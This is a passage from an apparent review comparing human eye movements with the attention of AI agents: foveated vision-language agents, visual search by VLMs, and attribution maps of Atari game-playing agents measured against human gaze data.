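A small network takes the VLM's internal features as input and gives a probability to each cell of a 20 by 20 grid, with cells 1.4 degrees wide. It learns by REINFORCE, with the average reward in a batch of pictures as the baseline. Each update also affects neighboring cells, because looking slightly to one side usually reveals much the same thing. The training set contained 24,000 pictures that the VLM described poorly when only a corner was sharp, so looking around was worthwhile.

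The blur was calibrated on how well 20 people described pictures that disappeared after two or four fixations. This gave α = 0.63 in the formula for sharpness, α/(α + θ), where θ is the distance in degrees from the nearest fixation. At 5 degrees, sharpness falls to 0.11. The calibration used 277 pictures, 86 of which were also among the 147 test pictures. The overlap probably matters little, since the calibration set only one number and used different people.

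The main test counted how often the first four fixations after the start landed on people, text, the center of the picture, and objects that are relevant or irrelevant to understanding the scene. The scene-description agent came closer to the 50 human viewers than two control agents that had the same design but different tasks. One control agent had to describe the smallest man-made object, and the other had to classify the scene by content, spatial layout and appearance. Both looked less at people, text and some of the relevant objects. The result favors scene description over these two tasks, but neither is a strong alternative explanation of free viewing. People don't usually look at a picture to find its smallest object, and they can tell whether a scene is dark or green without looking around much. Memorizing the scene would be a more plausible alternative.

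Changing the blur also made the agent less human-like. With α = 20, sharpness at 5 degrees is 0.80, so the VLM can interpret most of the picture wherever the agent looks, and the agent gains little by looking around. With α = 0.2, sharpness at 5 degrees is 0.04, which probably makes it hard to tell from a distance what is worth looking at. Both agents looked less at text and objects than people did. Because these settings are extreme, about 30 times weaker and 3 times stronger than the calibrated blur, the results show that the amount of foveation matters but not that the human amount gives the best match.

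The weakly foveated agent also had less center bias at its first fixation. Tatler and colleagues attributed center bias to the habits of photographers and the frame of the monitor. Murlidaran and colleagues add that for any viewer with a fovea, the center is a good place to look first because it keeps the distance to the rest of the picture small.

Another version of the agent learned without seeing descriptions of the sharp picture. It was rewarded for reducing the VLM's uncertainty about the next word, measured as the entropy −Σ p · log p and averaged over ten possible descriptions. This version matched people's fixation frequencies at least as well as the original. That makes the account more plausible for people, who are seldom told what a scene shows before they look at it. But the researchers trained this version only once, so its small advantage over the original may not be reliable.

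### What kind of thing, or which place?

DeepGaze, which learned from human fixations, did worse than the agent on the frequency measure but better on the two map measures.

| Model | AUC | Correlation with human map |
|---|---|---|
| DeepGaze | 0.931 | 0.63 |
| Agent, scene description | 0.905 | 0.37 |
| Agent, scene classification | 0.871 | 0.28 |
| GBVS, a salience model | 0.845 | 0.24 |
| Agent, smallest object | 0.809 | 0.18 |
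| Itti-Koch salience model | 0.533 | 0.06 |

Fixation frequencies measure how often a model looks at each kind of thing, averaged over many pictures. A model can match people's frequencies while looking at text too often in some pictures and too rarely in others. The map measures test whether it looks where people look in each picture, and a model trained on human gaze does clearly better on them than the agent. The agent's coarse grid may account for some of its low correlation. The scores also lack a center baseline, so it is unclear how much of the agent's AUC is due to center bias.

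DeepGaze did worse on fixation frequencies because it looked at people, text and relevant objects more often than human viewers did. Murlidaran and colleagues suggest that this happened because DeepGaze learned from three to five seconds of viewing, while they analyzed only the first four fixations. Their method of obtaining fixations from DeepGaze is another likely cause. DeepGaze produces one map per picture, and they visited its peaks from highest to lowest, as the model of Itti and colleagues does. If a map gives a face 60% of the probability and a lamp 40%, the first of these fixations always lands on the face. Drawing fixations at random in proportion to the map's probabilities would be a fairer test of the frequencies it predicts.

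The researchers then tested the agent, without further training, on 40 pictures that 6,720 people aged 5 to 72 had viewed in a study by Linka and colleagues. The agent again looked at people, text and touched objects in roughly the same proportions as the viewers did, and it matched adults better than the control models did. With so many viewers, the human averages are very precise, but 40 pictures are a small sample of scenes.

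This test also showed that the agent looked mostly at bodies, while human viewers looked mostly at heads. In both datasets, the agent looked at people less often than human viewers did. When Murlidaran and colleagues also prompted the VLM to identify people if possible and describe their gender and feelings, the agent looked at people about as often as human viewers did, but still too little at their faces. The researchers point out that compact VLMs are not as good with faces as humans are. The researchers' blur also leaves out crowding, which makes things in peripheral vision harder to recognize when other things surround them.

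### Are the "relevant" objects a fair test?

The labels for relevant and irrelevant objects also come from a language model. A program deletes each object from the picture in turn, has a multimodal language model describe what is left, and measures how much the description changes. An object counts as relevant if deleting it changes the description at least 95% as much as deleting the most influential object does. In their results, Murlidaran and colleagues call this model "the VLM", which is also their name for the model inside the agent.

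This favors the agent, because its reward and the relevance labels measure nearly the same thing. The agent earns a reward for revealing whatever changes a VLM's description most, and an object counts as relevant if removing it changes a VLM's description most. The agent's preference for relevant objects therefore mainly shows that its training worked. Using two different VLMs would reduce the problem but not remove it, since VLMs learn from similar data.

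The human result doesn't have this problem because no VLM guided the 50 viewers, who also favored the relevant objects. A segmentation program outlined the people and the researchers outlined the text by hand, so those labels don't depend on deleting objects either.

For validation, Murlidaran and colleagues cite *Semantic Saliency from Multi-Modal Large Language Model Scene Understanding Maps*, which describes the labeling method as fully automatic, with no fitted parameters or training. In *Scene Understanding Maps*, Murlidaran, Wen and colleagues (2025) compared the automatic maps with maps from the method they replace, and used the automatic maps to predict which object people fixate most while describing a scene. They also warn that deleting a very large object can leave artifacts that change the description even if the object isn't important. This kind of validation can show that the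 labels are meaningful for people, but not that the agent would do as well with labels from an independent source, such as human judges.

The choice of test pictures also helped the agent. The researchers kept pictures that the VLM described well and in which the most salient region was at least 2 degrees from the most important one. The second condition makes it easier to tell salience and meaning apart, but it also guarantees that salience models will often predict the wrong place. Linka and colleagues chose their 40 pictures for a different purpose, which makes them a useful check, and the agent still did better than the salience models on them.

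### How such an agent moves its gaze

Hassler, Henrich and colleagues (2026), in *FoAViS*, examined the eye movements themselves. Their agent takes 4,096 samples of the picture at each fixation. The samples lie on rings around the point of gaze, and each ring is larger than the last by the same factor, so they are dense in the middle and sparse at the edge. In log-polar coordinates,

ρ = log √(x² + y²) and φ = the angle around the point of gaze,

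the samples form an evenly spaced square grid that an ordinary network can process. This resembles the way the retina projects to the visual cortex. The agent then maps what it has seen back to its place in the picture and stores it in a 64 by 64 grid of memory cells. One network reads this memory to choose the next fixation, and another reads it to do the task.

The agent makes four fixations, always starting at the center. It is rewarded for each new fixation according to how much that fixation reduces the task error, so a useless one doesn't share the credit for a correct answer, as it would with the agent of Mnih and colleagues. Hassler and colleagues trained a separate agent for each of four datasets. Two of the tasks were to name the object in an ImageNet photograph and to name a digit among letters. The other two were to label every pixel of a scene, for example as sky, road or wall.

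Choosing where to look helped with all four tasks. On ImageNet, agents that chose their fixations reached an accuracy of 68.5%, compared with 63.7% for agents that trained and ran with random fixations. When the random-fixation agents followed the learned scanpaths, they reached 66.3%, so some of the benefit came from learning to see with well-chosen fixations. But the first look at the center alone gave 58.8%, so the agents had only a limited incentive to learn good eye movements.

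The researchers compared the agents' scanpaths with those of people viewing images from MIT1003. The agents viewed images from their own datasets, so the comparison covers general patterns of gaze movement, not whether agents and people look at the same things.

| Property | People | Agents |
|---|---|---|
| Saccade length | Mostly short | Longer |
| Direction | Horizontal and vertical more often than diagonal | The same on photographs; no preference with digits |
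| Change of direction | Many reversals, some continuations | Many reversals; slight continuation in one of the four tasks |
| Long saccades followed by short ones | Yes | No more than with random fixations |
| Center bias | Strong | Weaker |

The agents developed a preference for horizontal and vertical saccades similar to people's on photographs, but not on artificial images of scattered characters. The agents have no eye muscles, so the layout of natural scenes can produce this preference without any difference in effort between directions. Diagonal saccades take people more effort, which may strengthen their preference. The reversals are less informative, since any gaze that makes large jumps inside a frame soon has to turn back.

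People often make a long saccade to a new area and then several short ones to inspect it. To measure this, Hassler and colleagues expressed each saccade length relative to the average of its own scanpath and correlated it with the next one. This procedure creates a negative correlation by itself, because a length above the average must be balanced by others below it. For n independent lengths, the correlation between any two is −1/(n − 1), or −0.5 for three saccades and −0.14 for eight. The researchers therefore compared people and agents with random fixations. Long and short saccades alternated more in people than in the random fixations, but not in the agents.

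The agents also showed a form of inhibition of return. On photographs, the policy's score for a location fell sharply once the agent had looked there, then partly recovered. This is probably because a second look at a place adds little information, as with Najemnik and Geisler's ideal searcher. With the digits, the agents tended to stay on the target once they had found it.

Hassler and colleagues present the agents' tendency to avoid places they have just seen as a similarity to people, but they measured it only in the agents. It matches the behavior of people searching for something more closely than that of people viewing photographs, who show little sign of this tendency.

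Agents trained for the same task from different random starting points had similar movement statistics but often looked at different places. Hassler and colleagues gave two such agents the same picture and the same earlier fixations, and compared where each would look next. After the first choice, the two locations were on average at least 20% of the picture's width apart. This gap is large, though smaller than for agents with different tasks or for random fixations. Several ways of looking evidently work about equally well for the same task.

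This makes it risky to draw conclusions from the exact fixations of a single trained agent. Murlidaran and colleagues reduced the risk by averaging over five copies of their main agent, though they trained each control-task agent only once. People also differ from one another, but neither study tested whether agents differ as much as people do when looking at the same pictures.

### Is a task plus a fovea enough?

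The evidence for the task-optimization account is strongest for what people look at. An agent not trained on human gaze looked at roughly the same mix of things as people do, and the match got worse when the researchers changed its task or its blur. A task and a fovea can therefore produce much of the human pattern when the agent also has a VLM's knowledge of scenes, though people's gaze may develop differently.

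The account is also hard to refute. When the agent looked at people too rarely, Murlidaran and colleagues suggested that free viewing might include a second task, identifying people. That is plausible, but researchers who choose the tasks after seeing the data can find a combination that fits almost any pattern of gaze. They could test the account more strongly by fixing the tasks in advance and then predicting how people look at new kinds of pictures.

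Both agents can also move their gaze any distance without penalty. In people, long saccades take more time than short ones, interrupt clear vision for longer and land less accurately. Very large gaze shifts usually involve the head as well. Hassler and colleagues list these drawbacks as possible reasons why people's saccades are shorter than those of their agents, and conclude that foveation alone might not be enough to produce short saccades.

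The ideal searcher is evidence against that conclusion. It had no movement costs either, yet its saccades were typically as short as people's. Its visibility map came from measurements of human observers, and it could make as many fixations as it needed. The agents of Hassler and colleagues use a sampling pattern that nobody matched to human eyesight, and during training they have only three saccades in which to cover the picture. Either difference could lead to long jumps. Researchers could test these explanations separately by calibrating the sampling, allowing more fixations or adding a cost to the reward:

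reward = improvement on the task − λ · saccade length

The value of λ would have to come from separate measurements of the time and effort that saccades require in people. If researchers chose λ to reproduce human saccade lengths, the agent would be partly trained on human gaze.

These agents also do the same amount of processing at every fixation, while people look longer at places that are harder to take in. Fixation times may affect the path itself, since people's short saccades tend to follow short fixations. Hassler and colleagues suggest that an agent that controls how long it looks might develop the human pattern of long and short saccades, but they haven't built one.

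A related limitation is that the agents don't decide when to stop looking, although Mnih and colleagues tried this in preliminary experiments. They gave their agent an extra action that ended the viewing, and it learned to stop once it had enough information to answer with confidence. People viewing a picture freely usually keep looking after they have understood it, and they return to places they have already seen. The agent of Murlidaran and colleagues has no reason to do either. Every place it has visited stays sharp, so a second look reveals nothing new and earns no reward. An agent whose memory of earlier fixations fades, as NeVA's does, would have a reason to look again.

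## Do machines search for a target the way people do?

The same searches tend to be difficult for machines and people, but the two differ in where they look and in how they decide that a target is missing. One agent from 2024 makes saccades as short as people's, but people's scanpaths resemble each other more than they resemble the agent's. Several vision-language models make the most errors on the displays that slow people down, but on the hardest ones they often give the same answer whether or not the target is there.

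Search is a more informative test than free viewing because the experimenter knows what the viewer is trying to do. *Through the Looking Glass* warns against conflating the two, because the target strongly shapes gaze. Success is also easy to measure, so researchers can tell whether an agent with unusual scanpaths searches badly or just differently. When the target is missing, the viewer also has to decide when to stop looking.

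Knowing the goal helps people mainly when they have time to look around. In *HumanVQA*, Kang, Wang and colleagues (2026) had people answer questions about 960 pictures. Showing the question before the picture raised accuracy by 5.2 percentage points when people could look for as long as they liked, but by only 1.8 points when the picture appeared for 80 milliseconds, which is usually too short for an eye movement.

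### Searching photographs

COCO-Search18 is the standard collection of human search scanpaths. For this dataset, Chen, Yang and colleagues recorded about 300,000 fixations from 10 people who searched 6,202 photographs for 18 kinds of object, such as clocks, forks and stop signs (*COCO-Search18 fixation dataset for predicting goal-directed attention control*, 2021). According to *Target Features Affect Visual Search, A Study of Eye Fixations* (2022), people first saw the name of the target and some examples of it, then looked at a dot in the center of the screen and pressed a button to bring up the photograph. They answered "yes" or "no" with the triggers of a game controller as soon as they knew whether the target was there.

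Half of the photographs contain the target. According to *Predicting Goal-directed Human Attention Using Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2020), it had to cover between 1 and 10% of the picture, so that it was neither too small nor too obvious. The other photographs had to include at least two objects from the same family as the target, so that people couldn't answer "no" from the type of scene alone. For example, a person looking for a microwave might see a kitchen with an oven and a sink.

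Photographs that contain the target can make a machine's search look more human than it is. The dataset has about 100,000 usable fixations on these photographs, roughly three per person per picture. An agent that starts at the central dot and jumps straight to the target therefore shares the beginning and end of a very short human path, however it found the target. One of the three models that Chen and colleagues tested was an ordinary object detector, a useful control because it shows how much of human gaze can be predicted from the target's location alone.

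When the target is absent, scanpaths have no common endpoint and reveal more about the search itself. They also seem to need separate modeling. *Target-absent Human Attention* (Yang, Mondal and colleagues, 2022) presents a model that predicts when people give up as well as where they look. *Gazeformer* (2023) reports that its gaze-trained model reached the human ceiling on target-absent photographs only when it was trained on target-absent searches.

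### Collecting valuable targets

Everyday searches often involve several kinds of target of different value, such as coins in a pile. In *Gazing at Rewards*, Wang, Tan and colleagues (2024) set people and an agent called Visual Forager a search of this kind. The display was a 16 by 16 grid containing 90 to 120 small pictures of objects. Up to four kinds of object were targets, worth values such as 2, 4, 8 and 16 points, and there was a one-point penalty for clicking on anything else. A trial ended after 30 seconds or 20 clicks. For the 15 human participants, the items changed places every three seconds to stop them searching line by line.

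The agent never trained on human gaze. At each step, it does the following:

1. A network trained earlier to recognize objects processes the display, pooling information over larger areas the farther they are from the current fixation.
2. The agent compares the result with the features of each target, which gives one similarity map per target.
3. It adds a representation of the targets' values to every cell of the grid.
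4. A transformer turns this into a probability for each cell as the next fixation and a probability of clicking.

Visual Forager learns by an actor-critic method. The actor is the part that chooses fixations and clicks, and the critic estimates how many points the agent can still expect from the current situation. If the critic expects 40 more points and the next choice turns out to lead to 46, the choice has an advantage A of +6 and becomes more probable. The agent of Mnih and colleagues also compares its reward with a baseline, but a critic can adjust its estimate to each situation. To keep one lucky trial from changing the policy too much, training maximizes the average of

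min( r · A, clip(r, 1 − δ, 1 + δ) · A )

where r is the new probability of the choice divided by the old one, clip keeps r between the two limits, and δ is 0.05. If the old probability was 0.20, raising it above 0.21 brings no further benefit in that round of training.

The table compares the agent with people. Scores are percentages of the points that a searcher with perfect recognition would collect. The row for reward near fixations gives the average value of the targets within 1.5 degrees of each fixation when values differ and all targets are equally common. The last two rows compare scanpaths with a person's.

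| Measure | People | Visual Forager | Random fixations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score, values differ | 87.4% | 72.6% | – |
| Score, valuable targets are rarer | 84.1% | 67.1% | – |
| Score, equal values, some targets rarer | 93.1% | 81.6% | – |
| Average saccade | 4.05° | 4.06° | – |
| Reward near fixations | 3.30 | 8.08 | 2.75 |
| ScanMatch (higher is more similar) | 0.317 | 0.247 | 0.160 |
| Edit distance (lower is more similar) | 47.5 | 55.9 | 60.1 |

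Wang and colleagues call the agent's rewards comparable to people's, but people's were 12 to 17 percentage points higher. The agent may have done worse partly because it seems to have had less time. It has no eyes or hands to slow it down, so the researchers counted each fixation as 336 milliseconds and each click as 776, which they estimated from the human data. People averaged 67 fixations and 17 clicks per trial, which would take about 36 seconds at the agent's rates. People fit them into 30 seconds, probably because their eyes can move on while the hand is still clicking.

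Visual Forager's saccades are close in length to people's. Random jumps across the grid would average about 18 degrees, so the match isn't trivial. It also bears on why the agents of Hassler and colleagues made longer saccades than people. Every fixation takes Visual Forager the same time, however far away it is, yet its saccades are short. When Wang and colleagues removed the loss of detail in peripheral vision, the saccades got longer. This fits the evidence from the ideal searcher that limited eyesight can keep saccades short without any penalty for movement.

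However, the result depends on how quickly detail falls off. The researchers based the falloff on recordings from macaques. When they doubled its rate, the average saccade shrank to 2.26 degrees and the score fell to 6.4%. The agent learned most of its fixation policy with sharp vision everywhere, and the researchers added the blur only in a second stage of training, after freezing most of the network. Its saccades are therefore probably short because blur weakens the match with distant targets, not because the agent learned a strategy for coping with blur.

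People and the agent differ more in what they look at. The average reward near people's fixations was only 20% above chance, while the average near the agent's fixations was nearly three times chance. People still earned more points. They made about four fixations per click, presumably many of them to see what was there, and they sometimes clicked on items they weren't looking at, which the agent can't do.

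People and the agent both preferred to click the most valuable targets. The researchers measured this preference with a bias ratio, (P − S) / (P + S), where P is a target's share of the clicks and S is its share of the targets still on the screen. If a target makes up a quarter of what is left but gets half of the clicks, the ratio is 0.33. For both people and the agent, the ratio was positive for the most valuable target and negative for the least valuable one, but they differed on the second most valuable target.

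The agent closed 56% of the gap between random fixations and another person's scanpath when measured by ScanMatch, but only a third when measured by edit distance. Random fixations are also a weak baseline because they jump all over the grid. A better baseline would be an agent that always moves to the nearest item it hasn't visited. It would also make short saccades, so comparing against it would show how much of the similarity depends on the targets and their values.

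The human gaze data were less useful for training. A version of the agent trained to imitate people's eye movements and clicks scored between 48.5 and 61.7% in the three conditions, worse than the version that learned from rewards. Wang and colleagues attribute this to the small amount of human data.

### Deciding that a target is absent

Psychologists have long measured search by its slope, the time that each additional item adds. Suppose a person checks items one at a time, needs 50 milliseconds for each, and stops on finding the target. With n items, they check (n + 1)/2 on average if the target is present and all n if it is absent. The slope is therefore 25 milliseconds per item when the target is present and 50 when it is absent, a ratio of two. Many experiments have found a ratio of about two, though models that process several items at once can also produce it.

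Zhang and colleagues asked 1,250 people whether a display contained a solid yellow square or cube. In August 2025, they gave the same displays to three lightweight Google models: Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and Gemma 3 27B. The models had to answer 0 or 1 without reasoning first. There were nine kinds of display, each in a flat and a three-dimensional version. The researchers ranked these 18 combinations by human errors and by model errors, and the two rankings correlated at 0.82. Model errors correlated more strongly, at 0.91, with the time people took to answer.

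The models' errors looked quite different once the researchers separated displays with and without the target. People took longer to answer when the target was missing, except in the easiest searches, but they made fewer errors. In the hardest searches the extra time fell short of the twofold pattern, which suggests that people gave up earlier. The models had no way to take longer, and seemed to fall back on a default answer. With 256 items, they behaved as follows:

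- Among yellow circles and blue squares, they missed the target at most 9% of the time but reported it in more than half of the displays that didn't contain it.
- Among textured yellow squares, they missed it about half the time and almost never reported it wrongly.
- In the hardest three-dimensional search, they missed it in up to 79% of displays, with almost no errors when it was absent.

An overall error rate hides these biases. A model that misses 79% of targets but never reports one that isn't there is wrong on about 40% of all displays. So is a model with the opposite bias, or a person who makes errors 40% of the time whether or not a target is present. Zhang and colleagues cite a similar reversal between present and absent targets in reasoning models, where researchers can estimate effort from the number of tokens a model generates before answering. The problem may therefore also affect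 models that reason before they answer, though newer and larger models could behave differently.

### Why shared difficulty need not mean a shared process

Errors can rise with the number of items even if a machine doesn't search at all. Suppose it examines the whole display in one step but has a 0.5% chance of mistaking any one distractor for the target. If it treats the items independently, its chance of a false alarm is

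1 − (1 − 0.005)ⁿ

or 2% with 4 items and 72% with 256. If the distractors look so different from the target that the chance is only 0.001% per item, false alarms stay below 0.3% even with 256 items. The machine would therefore handle a unique color easily and struggle with combinations of features, as people do, without eye movements or anything like attention. Similar distractors are hard for any observer that makes mistakes.

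In *I Spy With My Model's Eye*, Burden, Prunty and colleagues (2025) found this pattern in GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model. The model had to identify which quarter of a picture contained a 2 among 5s, or a 5 among 2s. When the target had its own color, accuracy averaged 85% and didn't fall as the number of distractors rose to 99. When all the digits had the same color, accuracy fell as distractors were added. Training GPT-4o on 100 or 1,000 examples of the harder search substantially improved its performance, even with more distractors than the examples contained. People also get better at such searches with practice, but many different processes could produce this resemblance too.

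A difference in process can even produce the same ranking of difficulty in people and models. *Visual serial processing deficits explain divergences in human and VLM reasoning* (2025) reports that models became less accurate on the tasks that took people longer, and attributes this to the models' limited ability to process things one after another. On this account, people take extra steps when a display is hard, and a model that can't take those steps makes errors. That would also explain why model errors in the yellow-square study correlated so strongly with human response times, although the stimuli alone could produce the same correlation.

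Better evidence comes from changes that should affect one process more than another. In the yellow-square study, one display of 128 items consisted of the target, 64 yellow circles and 63 blue squares. Another replaced some of the non-target items with blue circles, leaving only 42 yellow circles. People found the second display easier, probably because they ignored everything blue and had 43 yellow items to check instead of 65. It was harder for the models, so they apparently didn't narrow the search in this way.

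People did better when the target was near the center of the screen, where their eyes started, and in most comparisons did worse when it was on the left. The models' errors hardly depended on the target's position, as one would expect of systems that receive the whole picture at once. A good match between the searches that people and models find difficult therefore can't replace a comparison of their scanpaths.

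### Models that crop and zoom

Some vision-language models now search in several steps. The model first receives the whole picture, often at reduced resolution, and requests an enlarged crop if it can't find the information it needs. It then answers or requests another crop. *CVSearch* describes two common strategies. In one, a separate vision program proposes regions to inspect, which is efficient but fails if the program misses the target. In the other, the model scans the whole picture piece by piece, which takes more computation and can split objects between pieces. *CVSearch* presents a system that first assesses the information it already has and then chooses between these strategies.

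These crops resemble a hard-attention agent's glimpses, since each one can affect the next choice. *An Exam for Active Observers* (Zhang, Tao and colleagues, 2026) describes human vision as the same sort of closed loop, in which provisional hypotheses keep redirecting gaze. But the review *Foveation* (2026) points out that inspecting selected regions at uniformly high resolution differs considerably from moving a fovea. A person's view of the scene is continuous, and peripheral vision helps guide each movement. A model that scans the picture tile by tile may use no such guidance.

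Machines and people can also have very different access to detail. V\* is a benchmark of questions about small things in large pictures, with a published human accuracy of 98.95%. Kang and colleagues' participants scored only 60.6%, where guessing would give 50%, although they knew the question and had unlimited time. They saw each picture at a fixed width of at most 6.7 inches and couldn't enlarge it. On one V\* question, 13 of 14 vision-language models answered correctly, but at most two out of five people did in any viewing condition. The two human scores aren't strictly comparable, because Kang and colleagues used only a sample of the questions and two possible answers, but the gap is large enough to suggest that people couldn't see some of the targets.

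Comparing the crops with human scanpaths on such pictures would therefore confuse differences in search strategy with differences in eyesight. People would need to be able to zoom too, and researchers would have to record both their zooming and their eye movements. Researchers would also have to decide what counts as a match, since a person may make a dozen fixations within an area that the model views as a single crop.

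Zooming provides detail, but the model still has to use that detail to choose where to look next. *VLMs have Tunnel Vision* (2025) tested this with tasks in which the evidence at one place leads to another. Leading models of the time, including Gemini 2.5 Pro, barely exceeded chance on two versions of the tasks that people find trivial. Those models are now more than a year old. A test of current agents could put a clue to the target's location in another part of the picture and check whether the next crop goes to the target.

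## Do game-playing agents attend to what human players watch?

As game-playing agents learn, their decisions depend more on the parts of the screen that human players look at, but the resemblance remains modest. In the best-known comparison, from 2020, the correlation between agents' attribution maps and human gaze maps rose from 0.17 before training to 0.32 after. Later work found that agents can reach the same score while relying on different objects. A 2026 agent that has to choose where to look produced heat maps like people's early in a game, but its scanpaths didn't match theirs.

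Most of this research uses games for the Atari 2600, a home console from 1977. An agent can learn to play them from the raw pixels, and researchers can compare attention with the game score.

### Blurring the screen to find what matters

A standard Atari agent receives the whole screen at every step, usually as a small grayscale image. It never picks a place to look, so researchers have to infer which regions its decisions depend on. Greydanus, Koul and colleagues (2017), in *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents*, did this by blurring one patch at a time:

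1. Make a blurred copy of the current frame I.
2. Blend the copy into the frame around a point (i, j), using a mask M that is strongest at that point and fades out within a few pixels.
3. Run the agent's policy network on the altered frame and measure how much its output changes.
4. Repeat this for every fifth pixel across and down.

If u(I) is the list of scores that the network gives to the possible actions, the formulas are

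I′ = (1 − M) · I + M · blurred I

S(i, j) = ½ · ‖u(I) − u(I′)‖²

Suppose an agent in Pong scores "stay", "up" and "down" at 2.0, 1.0 and 0.5. Blurring the ball changes the scores to 1.2, 1.6 and 0.5, so S = ½ · (0.8² + 0.6²) = 0.5. Blurring an empty corner changes one score by 0.1, so S = ½ · 0.1² = 0.005. The ball is therefore bright on the map, while the corner is barely visible.

Greydanus and colleagues tested the method on agents with a known weakness. They added pixels to the top of the screen that revealed an expert's next move, and trained agents to copy the expert. These agents played so much like normal ones that the researchers couldn't tell them apart by watching, but the maps highlighted the extra pixels.

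A dark region is harder to interpret. The map of a strong Pong agent was almost dark at the approaching ball, and Greydanus and colleagues attribute this to the ball's predictable movement. The agent also has a memory, and the method blurs only the latest frame, so the agent may still have had the ball's position from earlier frames. Huber, Limmer and André (2021), in *Benchmarking Perturbation-based Saliency Maps for Explaining Atari Agents*, compare five variants of the method. Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019), in *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, argue that such maps are better for exploring an agent's behavior than for explaining it.

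### Human players with time to look

The human data come from *Atari-HEAD* (Zhang, Walshe and colleagues, 2019), which recorded the gaze and key presses of four amateur players over 117 hours and 20 games. The game paused at every frame until the player pressed a key. Holding a key down ran it at 20 frames per second, a third of normal speed.

The slow pace helps match each recorded action to the screen that prompted it. People need 250 to 300 milliseconds to react, so at full speed each action would be recorded 15 to 18 frames after that screen. The slow pace also gives players time to inspect a difficult scene. In the game Frostbite, one simple situation took a player a single fixation and 217 milliseconds, while a complicated one took several eye movements and 1,158 milliseconds. With more time, players scored higher, averaging 440 points in Breakout, compared with 32 in an earlier study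 of people playing at full speed. Atari-HEAD is therefore a reasonable reference for agents, which aren't under time pressure either, but it may not show where people look in ordinary play.

### The first large comparison

*Machine versus Human Attention in Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks* (Guo, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) used this dataset to study 540 agents in six games: Breakout, Freeway, Frostbite, Montezuma's Revenge, Ms. Pac-Man and Seaquest. The agents learned with Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), a widely used algorithm for learning from rewards. For each game, the researchers took 100 frames from a trained agent's play and blurred parts of each frame to make attribution maps.

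No person had looked at those frames, so most of the "human" maps are predictions. Guo and colleagues trained a network on the Atari-HEAD recordings and used it to estimate where people would look. On recordings not used in training, its maps had an average correlation of 0.56 with real gaze.

The agents' attention maps were compared with human gaze maps using correlation and Kullback-Leibler divergence. Correlation penalizes an agent both for missing places where people look and for relying on places where they don't. The second penalty may be unfair, since a player can attend to an enemy at the side of the screen without looking at it. Kullback-Leibler divergence mainly penalizes an agent for missing places where people look. By both measures, the agents' maps became more like the human maps over training.

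More than half of the final correlation of 0.32 was present before training. An untrained network already responds to high-contrast objects, which people often look at. After training, the agents' maps resembled human gaze more than maps of motion or salience, so learning did more than strengthen the response to whatever stands out.

The correlation of 0.32 is hard to judge because Guo and colleagues report no human ceiling, which would be hard to estimate since two players rarely reach the same screen. Agents that differed only in their random seed had far more similar maps, with an average correlation of 0.92. The blurring method may also lower the correlation with gaze. When Beylier and colleagues applied several methods to agents playing a version of Pong, blurring put more than 60% of the relevance on the background.

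The comparison also lacks a center baseline. Krauss and Yairi (2025), in *Deriving Decision-Relevant Visual Features from Human Gameplay for Reinforcement Learning*, included one in a related study of six games, including three of the same ones. They trained networks to pick out small parts of the screen from which another network could predict the player's next action, then measured how much predicted human gaze fell on those parts. On a scale where 1 is chance, the parts that predicted human actions scored 3.75, those that predicted agents' actions scored 3.25, and a patch at the center of the screen scored 2.92. The difference between people and agents wasn't statistically reliable, and much of the agents' score may come from the center alone.

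### Does human-like attention raise the score?

Guo and colleagues also found that agents' scores rose as their attention became more similar to human gaze, with an average correlation of 0.81 across ten stages of training. But both tend to rise during training, so they would be correlated even if neither affected the other.

The link looks less secure in the results for individual games. The first three columns of numbers show how closely the score followed similarity to predicted human gaze, to motion on the screen, and to real human fixations over the stages of PPO training. The comparison with real fixations was a separate check on frames from human play. It counted how many fixated places had above-average values on the agent's map. The last column covers 24 finished models trained with other algorithms. Montezuma's Revenge is missing because the PPO agents never scored in it.

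| Game | Predicted gaze | Motion | Real fixations | Other algorithms, predicted gaze |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 0.66 | 0.64 | 0.58 | 0.63 |
| Freeway | 0.88 | 0.77 | 0.88 | 0.74 |
| Frostbite | 0.79 | −0.09 | −0.46 | 0.30 |
| Ms. Pac-Man | 0.91 | 0.82 | 0.68 | 0.93 |
| Seaquest | 0.82 | −0.12 | 0.84 | 0.55 |
| Average | 0.81 | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.63 |

In Breakout, similarity to motion followed the score almost as closely as similarity to human gaze did, and in Freeway and Ms. Pac-Man it followed the score only somewhat less closely than gaze similarity did. In Frostbite, the link disappeared when the researchers used real fixations. The last column is better evidence because it compares finished models, which removes the shared trend over training. But the 24 models come from only a few algorithms, and a weak algorithm could produce both a poor score and an unfocused map.

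How closely the agents' attention matched people's also depended on how much the agents valued later rewards. The discount factor γ sets this, since a reward k steps away counts for γᵏ of its value. With γ = 0.9, a reward 50 steps away counts for 0.5%, and with the usual 0.99 it counts for 61%. Averaged over the games, attention was most human-like at 0.9. In Seaquest, agents with that setting relied on an approaching enemy, while those with 0.99 or more also relied on the oxygen gauge at the bottom of the screen. Guo and colleagues suggest that people keep such slowly changing things in memory and check them only now and then, so they seldom look at the gauge.

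On average, attention was most human-like at 0.9, but the peak was at 0.5 in Seaquest and 0.99 in Montezuma's Revenge. The average score was also highest at 0.9, but most games had their best score at 0.99, so the most human-like agent was not always the highest-scoring one.

Agents can also fail while attending to the right things. Guo and colleagues collected frames from just before an agent lost a life. In Montezuma's Revenge, the agents' attention maps were less human-like in these frames than usual, and one agent missed an enemy that a person would have watched. In Ms. Pac-Man and Seaquest, the maps were more human-like than usual. The researchers conclude that the agents saw the danger but chose the wrong action. That is plausible, but the similarity may have risen simply because an enemy is usually next to the player's character just before a death, so the agent's and the human's maps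 are likely to concentrate on the same spot.

### What players use without looking at it

Even if an agent and a player used the same information, the agent's attribution map and the player's gaze map could differ, because players can use things they aren't looking at. Krauss and Yairi (2026), in *Estimating Central, Peripheral, and Temporal Visual Contributions to Human Decision Making*, estimated how much gaze leaves out. They trained networks to predict the actions of the Atari-HEAD players, then removed one source of information at a time. They measured how much of the networks' advantage over always guessing the most common action was lost each time.

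Hiding everything more than about 6 degrees from the player's gaze removed between 35 and 44% of that advantage. Leaving out the gaze data but showing the whole screen removed only 2 to 3%. In one scene from Space Invaders, the player looks at the aliens while their cannon sits under a shield at the bottom of the screen. The player moves right to get a clear shot, but a network whose input leaves out the cannon predicts that the player will fire.

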